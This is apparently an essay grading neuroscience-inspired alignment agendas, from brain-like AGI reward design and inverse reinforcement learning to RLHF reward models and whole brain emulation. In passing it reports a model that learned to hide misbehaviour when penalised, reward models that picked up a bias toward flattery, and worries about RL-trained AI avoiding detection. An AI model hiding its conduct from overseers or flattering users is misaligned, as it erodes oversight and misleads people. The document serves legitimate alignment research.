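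The evidence isn't decisive, because his standard for AGI is demanding. He asks whether an AI could, without human help, found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue. Solving difficult problems that people have chosen doesn't show that an AI could do this. But his forecast is also hard to test. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, and adds that it might take more or less time. Because the plateau he predicts could always come next year, it gives other researchers little reason to change their plans.

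His work could still matter if he is wrong about the plateau. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) warns that many reasons for feeling comfortable about current LLMs are getting weaker. One is that the models acquire most of their abilities by imitating human text, and Byrnes maintained in July 2026 that this was still true. If reinforcement learning comes to supply most of their abilities instead, his argument about getting caught would apply to them too. The threat would then come from the AI that companies are already building, without anyone having to reverse-engineer a brain first.

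### Grading the programme

The two-subsystem picture and the account of social instincts both get a (d) on the payoff test. They may be right about the brain, but nobody has used them to specify what an AI should value. Byrnes's two plans also get a (d), because neither is developed enough to try on a working agent.

The argument against behaviour-only rewards narrowly gets a (c). Other alignment researchers have debated it, and their criticism led Byrnes to correct parts of it, but few have built on it. Its central idea also draws little on neuroscience. It is common knowledge that punishment can teach people to hide things, and Baker's group, without using any theory of the brain, found a model doing the same. The brain adds an example of a reward system that responds to thoughts and often, though not always, produces decent behaviour when nobody is looking.

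The programme has produced no method for oversight. Nobody can test a reward function on a brain-like AGI before one exists, so the programme's low grades are less damaging than they would be for an agenda aimed at current systems. But Byrnes wants workable ideas to be ready before developers need them, and his own review offers only two plans, both with severe problems. After years of work on the neuroscience, he believed he understood the relevant parts well enough to move on, but then found that most of the alignment problem remained.

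## Whether values can be read off a complete account of a mind

Byrnes wants to learn enough about human kindness to write something like it into an AI. Other researchers have hoped that an AI could instead work out what people value by studying them. If people's behaviour did not reveal enough, a complete account of their brains might. That would be the most direct way for an understanding of minds to solve value specification.

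### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for doing this. They assumed that the person or animal behaves optimally, and found that a large set of reward functions still fits its behaviour.

Suppose a woman always walks home through the park. She may like the park, or it may simply be the quickest way. She may also care about nothing at all, since every route is optimal if all rewards are zero. There is a subtler possibility too. Give each place s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(next place) − Φ(present place) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount on later rewards. If she keeps moving from place to place for ever, the additions come to

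[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

because all the other terms cancel. The total depends only on where she starts, so it cannot affect which way she goes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour alone can never distinguish between rewards that differ in this way, even if the observer knows exactly how random her choices are.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed behaviour look better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule of thumb excludes the all-zero reward, but the woman's real reward may differ from the one chosen this way.

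The ambiguity matters more for some purposes than for others. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a machine meant only to imitate someone can use any reward that helps it do so, but one meant to understand the person's motives needs the right reward. Economists have the same problem when they infer preferences from choices. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a wrong reward can fit a person's behaviour perfectly and still wrongly predict what they would do in different circumstances.

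One remedy is to change the circumstances and watch what the person does. If the woman moves house and still goes through the park, she probably likes it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that an observer who chooses the right environments can work out a person's rewards, except for harmless details such as their scale. But the result assumes that the person always acts optimally.

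### People who make mistakes

The usual way to allow for mistakes is to assume that they are random. If someone chooses between A and B, which have rewards R_A and R_B, the chance of choosing A is

P(A) = exp(bR_A) / (exp(bR_A) + exp(bR_B)).

The number b measures how reliably the person's choices follow their rewards. If b is zero, they choose at random, and if it is large, they nearly always take the better option. If b is negative, they tend to take the worse one.

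Suppose a man picks crisps over an apple 73% of the time. The formula then requires b(R_A − R_B) = ln(0.73/0.27), which is about 1. If b is 1, crisps are worth about 1 more to him than the apple. If b is 2, they are worth about 0.5 more. If b is −1, they are worth about 1 less, and he usually picks the snack he values less. All three versions predict the same 73%, so observing more of these choices would not show which one is right.

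Mistaking a b of 1 for a b of 2 does no harm if b is the same for all his choices, because it only changes the scale of the inferred values. But if he chooses jobs more carelessly than snacks, an AI that weighs one against the other may get his priorities wrong. Mistaking a b of −1 for a b of 1 is worse, because the AI would infer the opposite of what he wants. A b of −1 may be correct for a man who is trying to lose weight and eats crisps without thinking, though it would be a strange description of a whole person.

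### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem does not depend on this formula. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Let π be a person's policy, meaning what they would do in every possible situation. Assume that the AI already knows all of π, so that no further observation could teach it anything.
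2. Describe the person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's skills, biases and blunders. A pair fits if p(R) = π.
3. Every reward function fits with some planner, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce π regardless. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function at all.
4. The AI cannot simply play safe either. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function makes its shortfall from the best possible result at least half as large as the worst shortfall any policy could have.
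5. Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. Three absurd pairs do very well on this measure. In one, the person wants nothing and follows π mechanically. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever π prescribes. In the last, the person wants to avoid doing what π prescribes but always picks the worst option. Each program needs only π and a few extra lines, and no pair that fits can be much shorter, since it has to produce π too.
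6. Any sensible pair (p, R) also has an opposite, (−p, −R), in which the person wants the reverse of R and pursues it exactly backwards. The behaviour is the same and the program is about as long, so simplicity cannot tell an AI whether to help the person or thwart them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that any sensible pair would be more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible pair has to specify how biased the person is in every situation, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and may change their minds when somebody argues with them.

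Critics have replied that if brains do plan towards rewards, a sensible pair could be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce π. They add that similar reasoning would discredit physics. A physicist could claim that the universe began empty and that its only law is "then everything happens as it does", yet nobody concludes from this that simplicity is useless for finding laws of nature. This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't remove the tie between a sensible pair and its opposite. Physicists can also predict events without correctly separating laws from starting conditions, whereas an AI has to know which part of a person to serve and which to correct.

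We can easily break the tie by assuming that people are right more often than they are wrong, but we can't derive that assumption from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", and they hoped that a few of them plus enough data would determine the rest.

### What the brain's algorithm would add

The theorem is about behaviour. Two people can behave identically while their brains work differently, so someone who could read the algorithm each brain runs would have more evidence about their values than someone who could only observe their behaviour.

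Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect him to win because he is so confident. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Her algorithm would differ, however. If she wants the money, it calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. If she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates her chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

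But this works only if the part of the program named "chance of winning" actually represents the chance of winning. A brain has no such names written in it. The engineers who labelled the household robot's entry 41 "sadness" had the same difficulty.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and the AI learns the categories well enough to make sense of everything people have written about them. In the pessimistic one, the brain uses much of the same machinery for preferences, beliefs and biases. The moral preference for purity, for instance, recycles part of the emotion of disgust. The AI's categories would then fail outside the examples, and a smarter AI would do no better, because the categories were never well defined. Byrnes asked in a comment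 whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed Armstrong would say no, unless someone also had a way to derive the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

So the theorem suggests that someone would have to supply a notion of what counts as a value, but it doesn't prove that a complete account of the brain would leave values hidden. The dispute is over how much they would have to supply. One argument for optimism is that preferences are useful for prediction. When hockey teams change ends, an observer who predicts play from which goal each team is attacking has to revise only that one fact. LLMs also learn a grasp of human values from their training text, which is some further support, but people had already named their wishes and mistakes in that text.

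### Supplying the missing assumptions

If some assumptions are unavoidable, researchers can base them on what psychologists know about human biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers a person's preferences and certain biases together. One of these biases is hyperbolic discounting, which makes people impatient about rewards that are close. Suppose a reward R that arrives in D hours feels worth R/(1 + D), and that crisps give the man 6 at once while an apple gives him 10 an hour later. At the shelf, crisps feel worth 6 and the apple 5. Ten hours earlier, crisps felt worth about 0.55 and the apple about 0.83. He therefore plans to have an apple but then eats crisps. An AI that expected only random errors would see him choose crisps day after day and conclude that he preferred them.

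Researchers can only include biases they know about, and people have hundreds. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even when IRL accounts for non-exponential discounting, it generally cannot recover enough about a person's reward to determine what would be best for them.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether an AI could learn a person's biases by training a model of the person's planner. This method could infer rewards better than one that assumed the wrong bias. But to make the planner trainable, they had to replace an exact planning algorithm with an approximate one, and the resulting loss far outweighed the gain from learning the biases. They concluded that AI would need a middle ground, with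 some known biases built in. Their method also relied on assumptions. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, the planner either started out close to noisy rationality or learned from examples in which the researchers supplied the rewards.

Biases can sometimes make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so their behavior doesn't show which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

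Recent work has made the limits more precise. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds in which a person's life leaves identical records but the person wants different things done. Any method that relies on the records alone will be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds, however long the records are. Asking the person can settle what they want, if the answer is reliable. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still finding out how to get what they want. If the AI assumes only that their average regret becomes negligible, it can learn their favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the others. It can learn more if it assumes that their errors follow the formula with b.

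There may also be no fixed reward function to find. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) objects that IRL assumes preferences don't change, while people may like rock music at one age and electronic music at another. It treats rational choice as a norm people learn from their society, which would make it misleading to ask what a person's brain maximises.

### Reading rewards from the brain

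*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), the roadmap with seven proposals, suggests looking for the reward function in the brain as well as in behaviour. It proposes inferring the brain's rewards and its "loss functions", the quantities that the brain learns to reduce. Researchers could then give an AI the desirable ones and leave out drives such as aggression.

One idea is to infer reward from dopamine, which seems to signal the prediction error δ = r + γV′ − V. Rearranging gives r = δ − γV′ + V. For the household robot that found a socket in the study, δ was 4, V was 7, V′ was 10 and γ was 0.9, so r = 4 − 9 + 7 = 2, which is correct. But the calculation needs V and V′, the robot's expectations. A researcher who recorded only δ would have the true reward plus γV′ − V, the same kind of addition that made the woman's walk ambiguous, with V in place of Φ. Dopamine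 recordings would therefore leave much the same ambiguity as behaviour unless someone also measured what the brain expected. Mineault and colleagues also caution that these signals differ between neurons, depend on the animal's internal state and change over time.

Songbirds are the most encouraging case, because neuroscientists have found a learned reward and some of the circuit that computes it. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and then practises, and its dopamine neurons signal whether each attempt was better or worse than expected. Neuroscientists know much less about most human rewards, which have many components, often weaken as a need is met, and change over a lifetime.

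Another method is to train artificial networks on different objectives and see which network's internal activity best predicts brain activity. This has worked well for studying vision and hearing, but poorly for identifying objectives. Mineault and colleagues looked at nine datasets in Brain-Score, a benchmark for such comparisons, and found that scores for vision had stayed roughly flat for six years. In a study of language, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting brain responses to podcasts, even though the listeners spoke only English and so were presumably not translating from German.

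Even a complete list of the brain's rewards might be the wrong thing to give an AI. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, notes that people value things in many different ways, and asks which of them an AI should aim at. A man who sincerely wants to stop eating crisps may well get more dopamine from them than from apples. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) argues that human values are mainly concepts that the cortex learns through language, and that low-level rewards only help to connect them to behaviour. That account is openly speculative, but if it is right, a map of the reward circuits would not contain anything as specific as a belief in fair trials.

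### The formula that reached practice

AI companies use one piece of this work every day, the formula containing b. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a version in 1952 for ranking things that people compare two at a time. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived a more general version from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available.

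The reward models in RLHF typically use the formula with b set to 1. If a reward model scores one answer 1.5 and another 1.0, the formula predicts that a labeller will prefer the first answer 62% of the time. If the labeller does prefer it, training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the labeller prefers the second answer, training narrows the gap by a larger amount. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", which introduced the method in 2017, also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they occasionally click the wrong answer even when the choice is obvious.

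The theorem still applies here, because setting b to 1 is a normative assumption that labellers usually prefer the better answer and that their mistakes are random. This assumption is more reasonable here than in IRL, because labellers are trying to tell the machine something. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes a similar point about IRL, which relies on people showing what they want by doing it. For example, asking for coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making it at eight for several days while a robot watches.

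When labellers make systematic mistakes, the formula treats those mistakes as preferences. OpenAI reports that reward models can pick up unintended biases from their data, such as a bias towards flattery or superficial features of style. This is the same problem as with the man and the crisps, except that RLHF passes it on to everyone who uses the chatbot.

The choice formula gets an (a) for value specification, but it is poor evidence for the understand-first premise. Ernst Zermelo had already used the same model in 1929 to rate chess players from their results, without any theory of how they thought. Luce meant his axiom as a theory of choice, but people violate it. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the axiom predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time. Real commuters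 would mostly keep driving as often as before. RLHF took from psychology a method for turning comparisons into scores, and it is useful anyway, so it did not need the theory behind that method to be true.

IRL gets a (b) because it has recovered rewards in experiments, but companies don't use it to set the goals of their most capable models. Inferring the brain's loss functions gets a (d), as does the protocol in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which would use a mathematical theory of agents to learn what a user values but is still only a hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gets a (c) because others rely on it. For example, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites it in arguing that methods based only on behaviour need strong assumptions. The understand-first camp can claim some credit for the theorem, because Armstrong was affiliated with MIRI, which helped pay for the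 work.

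## Copying a whole brain

A sufficiently accurate copy of a person's brain would share the person's values because it would share everything else. No one would have to work out which parts of the brain were values, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would not be an obstacle. Whole brain emulation is unusual among the understand-first agendas because its supporters need to know a great deal about neurons but hope to do without a theory of intelligence.

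Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the plan in their 2008 roadmap. They supposed that engineers would need a complete record of the brain's small parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but would not have to understand the brain as a whole. They hoped engineers could copy a mind much as a clerk can copy a letter in a language he can't read. According to *Whole Brain Emulation*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, the roadmap concluded that human emulation would be possible before mid-century if technology kept improving and there was enough funding.

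Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. Their example is an LLM trained on somebody's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary. An emulation would either remember or report that it didn't. The difference matters for alignment because a program that only talks like a kind person may not act kindly in a situation the diary never covered.

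### Scanning a brain

To map a brain's wiring, scientists preserve it with chemicals after death and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. They photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and software traces every neuron from one slice to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes. The finished map is a connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how far this work, and the modelling based on it, had got by late 2025:

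| Animal | Neurons | Wiring maps | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten complete maps | Reproduce a few behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Images of several whole brains, with corrections under way | Predict how one eye-movement circuit behaves |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete maps of a female brain and a male central nervous system | Predict activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
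| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully corrected | Very simplified tests of computing power |

The map of the male fruit fly's brain covers more than 166,000 neurons. It drew wide attention in September 2026, when Google researchers presented it in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026).

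Better microscopes and AI tracing have made brain maps much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. These totals assume that mammalian neurons cost no more to trace than those of a zebrafish larva, though they are larger and more complicated in shape.

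*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (djbinder, 2026), an April 2026 memo by a forum writer, estimates what scanning a human brain would take by scaling up from a mouse brain. A mouse brain has a volume of 500 cubic millimetres, which at a resolution of 10 nanometres is 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, or three-dimensional pixels. A fast electron microscope records about 200 million voxels a second, so one microscope would need about 80 years to scan it. A human brain is 2,400 times as big, so scanning it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. The memo describes the mouse scan as if somebody had already done it, but no complete mouse connectome exists, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, so the mouse figure is better read as a calculation.

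Expansion microscopy, a newer method, could be much cheaper. Scientists soak tissue in a gel that swells to many times its original size, so that ordinary light microscopes can pick out synapses. The best existing version would take about 900,000 microscope-years to image a human brain. djbinder estimates that if somebody could combine it with existing, faster optics, the time would fall to 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to perhaps $4 billion.

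Neither price includes correcting the map. In the human sample, experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, so the plan depends on AI doing nearly all of the correction.

### Why nobody has copied a worm

Biologists published the wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986. The worm has about 300 neurons, and any laptop could store the map of their connections. Forty years later, nobody has faithfully emulated the worm. The most advanced model of the whole animal, BAAIWorm, can move like a worm but cannot learn, and it doesn't copy any particular worm.

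The main reason is that a wiring map shows which neurons connect but little about what the connections do. Electron microscopes reveal shapes but miss most of the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Scientists could make up for this by recording the neurons' activity, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that they have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once. They also rarely have a recording and a wiring map from the same animal.

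Even a perfect recording of neural activity might not be enough to copy a brain, because many different settings of a model can produce the same activity. Researchers also have to switch chosen neurons on or off and see how the others respond. Inferring a person's rewards from their behaviour poses much the same problem and has a similar remedy. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.

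Nobody knows how much of this detail a copy would need. In the 2023 discussion *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a participant bets that neuron membranes contain at least dozens of importantly different proteins, and that a scan would have to measure the density of each one across every cell. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that a scan might only need to identify each cell's type, if the human brain has only a few hundred types and each type behaves in roughly the same way wherever it occurs. Researchers can test such ideas most easily on small animals. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains, told MIT's McGovern Institute that the worm was the most promising place to start.

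Lifelike behaviour is poor evidence that a copy is accurate. In March 2026 Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walked, groomed its antennae and changed direction under the control of a model with 139,255 neurons, wired like a real fly's brain. Five months later, *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) described connecting a worm's connectome to a fly's simulated body. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network that turned the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very realistically, although worms have no legs, and Tuthill's group calls it "biologically meaningless". Eon's fly may still be accurate, but its walking can't show that it is. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that engineers had the male fly's neurons running Doom and playing Super Mario 64, but this doesn't show that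 a copy is accurate either.

### Why frozen synapses do not make a person

Eon's fly also cannot form memories, because its synapses never change (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026). Most brain models share this limitation. Zanichelli and colleagues do not require learning in what they call a "minimal brain emulation".

A human copy with frozen synapses would be severely impaired. Suppose engineers emulated a judge this way and asked her to decide a difficult case. She could follow a sentence, because activity circulating in her brain can hold it for a few seconds, and she might answer a simple question just as the real judge would. But by the end of the first witness's evidence she would have forgotten the beginning, and nothing she heard in the morning could change her mind later in the day. People with severe amnesia can still learn new skills, but she couldn't. The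 copy would lack the ability to learn and reconsider, which is part of what people value in a good judge.

To fix this, researchers need the rules by which neurons change. The rules work on several timescales:

- Within milliseconds, a neuron responds to its inputs. Scientists understand this fairly well.
- Over a fraction of a second to several seconds, a synapse that has just been busy becomes temporarily stronger or weaker.
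- Over minutes and hours, synapses change in more lasting ways, which is part of how memories form.
- Over days and weeks, the brain grows new synapses and removes old ones.

The slower changes are harder to study because a detailed scan destroys the tissue, so a scientist can't image the same synapse both before and after it changes. The alternative is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them in different ways, and examine each one at a chosen moment. By djbinder's estimate, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed, or whether neurons in a dish learn as they do in a brain.

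Small errors in these rules could change a person. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory, and so does lack of sleep, though neither alters the brain's overall wiring much, while some patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak. djbinder therefore suggests that a slightly inaccurate copy might be "effectively drunk or insane". This is a guess, but if it is right, a copy could pass a short conversation and still be unsafe to trust for a year.

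### What a copy would cost to run

Emulating a human brain in real time with fairly detailed neurons would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second. An H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ of the relevant kind, so a straightforward program would need around 200,000 of them. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so a program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives can skip almost all the work and would need fewer chips.

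Memory then becomes the limit. The program has to keep track of some 170 trillion synapses, which takes 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The memo's estimate for one emulation is the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which looks a little low. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 3 to 5 petabytes would fill about 38,000 to 63,000 of them unless the data could be compressed. The detailed calculation is in an appendix, and djbinder says Claude wrote most of the appendices.

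Running an emulation would cost more than hiring the person it copies, whatever the exact number of chips. With 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. It might run at up to five times human speed, but not much faster, because the chips have to exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. An hour of its thinking would therefore cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Even if chips became ten times cheaper, the emulation would still cost at least four times as much as the professional.

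The timing is also bad. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who co-led the 2025 survey, optimistically estimates that a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The optimistic date has hardly moved since the 2008 roadmap, which also put success before 2050. djbinder thinks AGI will probably come first, and that even with its help a human emulation would take at least six months and more likely over a year, because work on brain tissue and the growth of neurons can't be sped up much.

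### Would a copied person be safer than an AI?

Sandberg and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious technologies, chaired the institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) in Oxford. Participants hoped that faster progress on emulation could make the arrival of AGI less dangerous, because the world would have software minds that already shared human values. Supporters imagine copying trusted people many times during a crisis, carefully making an emulation more intelligent until it could compete with AGI, or studying an emulation as a working example of human values.

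According to the memo, this safety case is weak. The first use fails on cost and timing. The second requires everyone else to stop improving AI while the emulators catch up, and making a person vastly more intelligent could change their character far more than a sedative does. There is less need for the third, because LLMs already contain a great deal of information about human values and researchers can interview living people.

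A copied person also might not deserve the trust. People know a lot about judging one another's characters, but no one has ever been software that could copy and edit itself, with great power over everyone else. Emulations would also compete. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that emulated workers would copy themselves until their wages only just covered the cost of running them. *Whole Brain Emulation* adds that the values of whoever got copied most could come to dominate society. Choosing kind people to scan would not prevent this if the hardest workers were copied most.

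The memo is less convincing when it says that LLMs may be easier to trust because developers can see much more of what happens inside them. Developers can see every number in an LLM, but they often can't say what the numbers mean. An accurate human emulation would have at least one safety advantage, since its motives would be of a familiar kind. But nobody is likely to have one in time. The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that the world would agree to pause AI long enough for them to matter, which makes 1% overall. These are rough guesses, and the memo leaves aside what emulations might offer in the longer term, but Schons has also become less certain that emulation would help with alignment.

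### Dangerous halfway points

Late in 2026, one of the co-authors of MIRI's paper on logical induction argued that research on emulation is harmful even though a finished emulation would be very valuable. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody will jump from no emulation to a complete one. Researchers will first learn to copy parts of the brain, such as how a neuron learns or how a patch of cortex works.
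2. Some of those parts are what makes people intelligent. AI companies could take them, combine them with machine learning, and build more powerful AI.
3. A copy has humane values only if nearly everything about it is right. A partial copy may therefore be useful to an AI company long before it is anything like a good person.
4. Emulation is very hard, so a project that makes real progress will probably stop somewhere in the middle.

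On this view, solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem makes the world more dangerous. When researchers don't know how some part of the brain works, they are often tempted to train a network to fill the gap, as Tuthill's group did on purpose. This shortcut would make things worse because each trained part makes the copy less human, even though the result may work well.

Bostrom had expressed a similar worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He feared that a push for emulation would instead produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing a person's motives. He thought this kind of AI might be especially unsafe.

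People building brain emulations could try to keep their work secret, but the critic doubts that a project big enough to succeed could avoid leaks. They could also leave out the rules of learning, which are probably the most dangerous part to reveal, but then they would get only the frozen judge. Some people have asked whether a large team of short-lived copies could still do useful work by leaving notes for one another. The critic guesses that this would be hopeless with copies that last two minutes, but might barely work with copies that last five or ten hours.

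Another objection is that a mouse emulation would be harmless, so researchers could practise on mice. The critic replies that somebody else could take the emulated cortex, make it many times larger and train it. More generally, people who expect an emulation to rescue the world from AI must think that human minds can do something AI can't. If they are right, they will have that ability running on a computer before the emulation is finished, and AI companies will want it. Supporters who care only about an emulation's values can avoid this problem, but they still face the costs given in the memo.

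The argument is sound as far as it goes, but AI companies have so far found little in neuroscience that they can use. By 2023 even Hinton and Hassabis thought its influence on AI was fading. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI closer by only about a day. The critic accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, and says this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far yet. So both the danger of emulation research and the benefits its supporters hope for depend on the research going much better than it has.

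### Mapping the circuits for kindness

Steven Byrnes agreed with the critic about projects that aim at a complete human emulation, but he made an exception for connectomics, which he had defended in 2023. He ranks some connectomics projects among the work he is most enthusiastic about. He most wants a map of the steering subsystem, the inborn circuits that he thinks produce human drives.

He thinks this is fairly safe because the dangerous knowledge lies elsewhere. If the cortex runs one learning algorithm throughout, a small sample should reveal as much about it as a whole brain would, and neuroscientists have studied such samples for decades. A connectome is also a snapshot, so it might in principle show what an animal has learned, but not how the animal works out something new. LLMs are already very good at using what people know.

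Byrnes describes the steering subsystem, by contrast, as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function, such as keeping track of loneliness. He estimates that laboratories carefully work out about ten of these groups a year, so at that pace they would need centuries to finish. A connectome would help researchers decide which groups to study first by showing what each one connects to, but it would not reveal which group produces compassion.

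Byrnes concedes that even his favourite project might bring AGI slightly closer, but he thinks it is worth doing anyway. The critic replies that AI companies justified building powerful models in the same way, and that funders could not tell which projects were worth the risk. The critic compares this to a used-car lot that probably has a good car in it, where a buyer who can't tell which one it is should shop elsewhere. The critic also doubts that research that avoids the question of how intelligence works can explain what keeps a mind's values stable. Byrnes answers that bad arguments in the past are a reason to examine new ones carefully, but not to reject them without reading them.

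Byrnes makes the stronger argument about harm in this exchange, because he identifies which knowledge would be dangerous and explains why a wiring map adds little to it. His argument for the benefit is weaker because it relies on his disputed division of the brain and his unfinished plan for copying social instincts. He hopes for a basic human connectome by about 2040, or 2050 if money is short. If AGI arrives much sooner, the connectome will come too late to help build it.

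### Verdict

Whole brain emulation gets a (d) on the payoff test for both value specification and oversight. Nobody has copied the values of any animal or person, and nobody uses a connectome to decide what an AI should aim for or to check what it is doing. Connectomes also get a (d) for now, though they are a remarkable achievement in neuroscience and Byrnes may yet find a use for them in alignment.

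The agenda is a poor test of whether a theory of intelligence has to come first, because its founders hoped to do without one. Work on the worm suggests that they underestimated how much they would have to understand about neurons. Most of the useful help between the fields has gone from AI to neuroscience. AI companies and laboratories have given neuroscientists the software that traces neurons, and without it they would still have only photographs of the fly's brain rather than a map of its wiring.

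## Training AI systems to resemble the brain

Nobody can copy a whole brain yet, but researchers can record how part of one responds to pictures or stories and train an AI to respond similarly. If people are dependable partly because of how their brains represent the world, an AI trained on these recordings might become more dependable too.

The 2024 NeuroAI roadmap by Mineault and colleagues makes the fullest case for trying this. It evaluates seven proposals and sorts them by the safety problem they address. Its categories of specification and assurance correspond roughly to value specification and oversight. It adds robustness, which means coping safely with unexpected or deliberately misleading inputs. Proposals to simulate a mind could in principle help with all three.

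| Proposal | Problem it targets |
|---|---|
| Model the brain's sensory systems and build what makes them reliable into AI | Robustness |
| Simulate an animal's brain and body from recordings of its activity and behaviour | Simulation |
| Simulate the brain in biophysical detail | Simulation |
| Build better cognitive architectures | Simulation, assurance |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Specification, robustness |
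| Infer the brain's loss functions | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods to interpret AI | Assurance |

Mineault and colleagues accept the common criticism that neuroscience has moved far too slowly to affect AI development. They estimate that the number of neurons scientists can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues still described neuroscience and AI as "only loosely inter-connected" in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which followed a workshop in August 2025.

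Researchers have made progress in training networks to resemble the brain, first for vision and then for language. This work is further along than inferring the brain's loss functions, which is mostly a hope, and detailed simulation, which has not yet reproduced a worm.

### Matching a mouse

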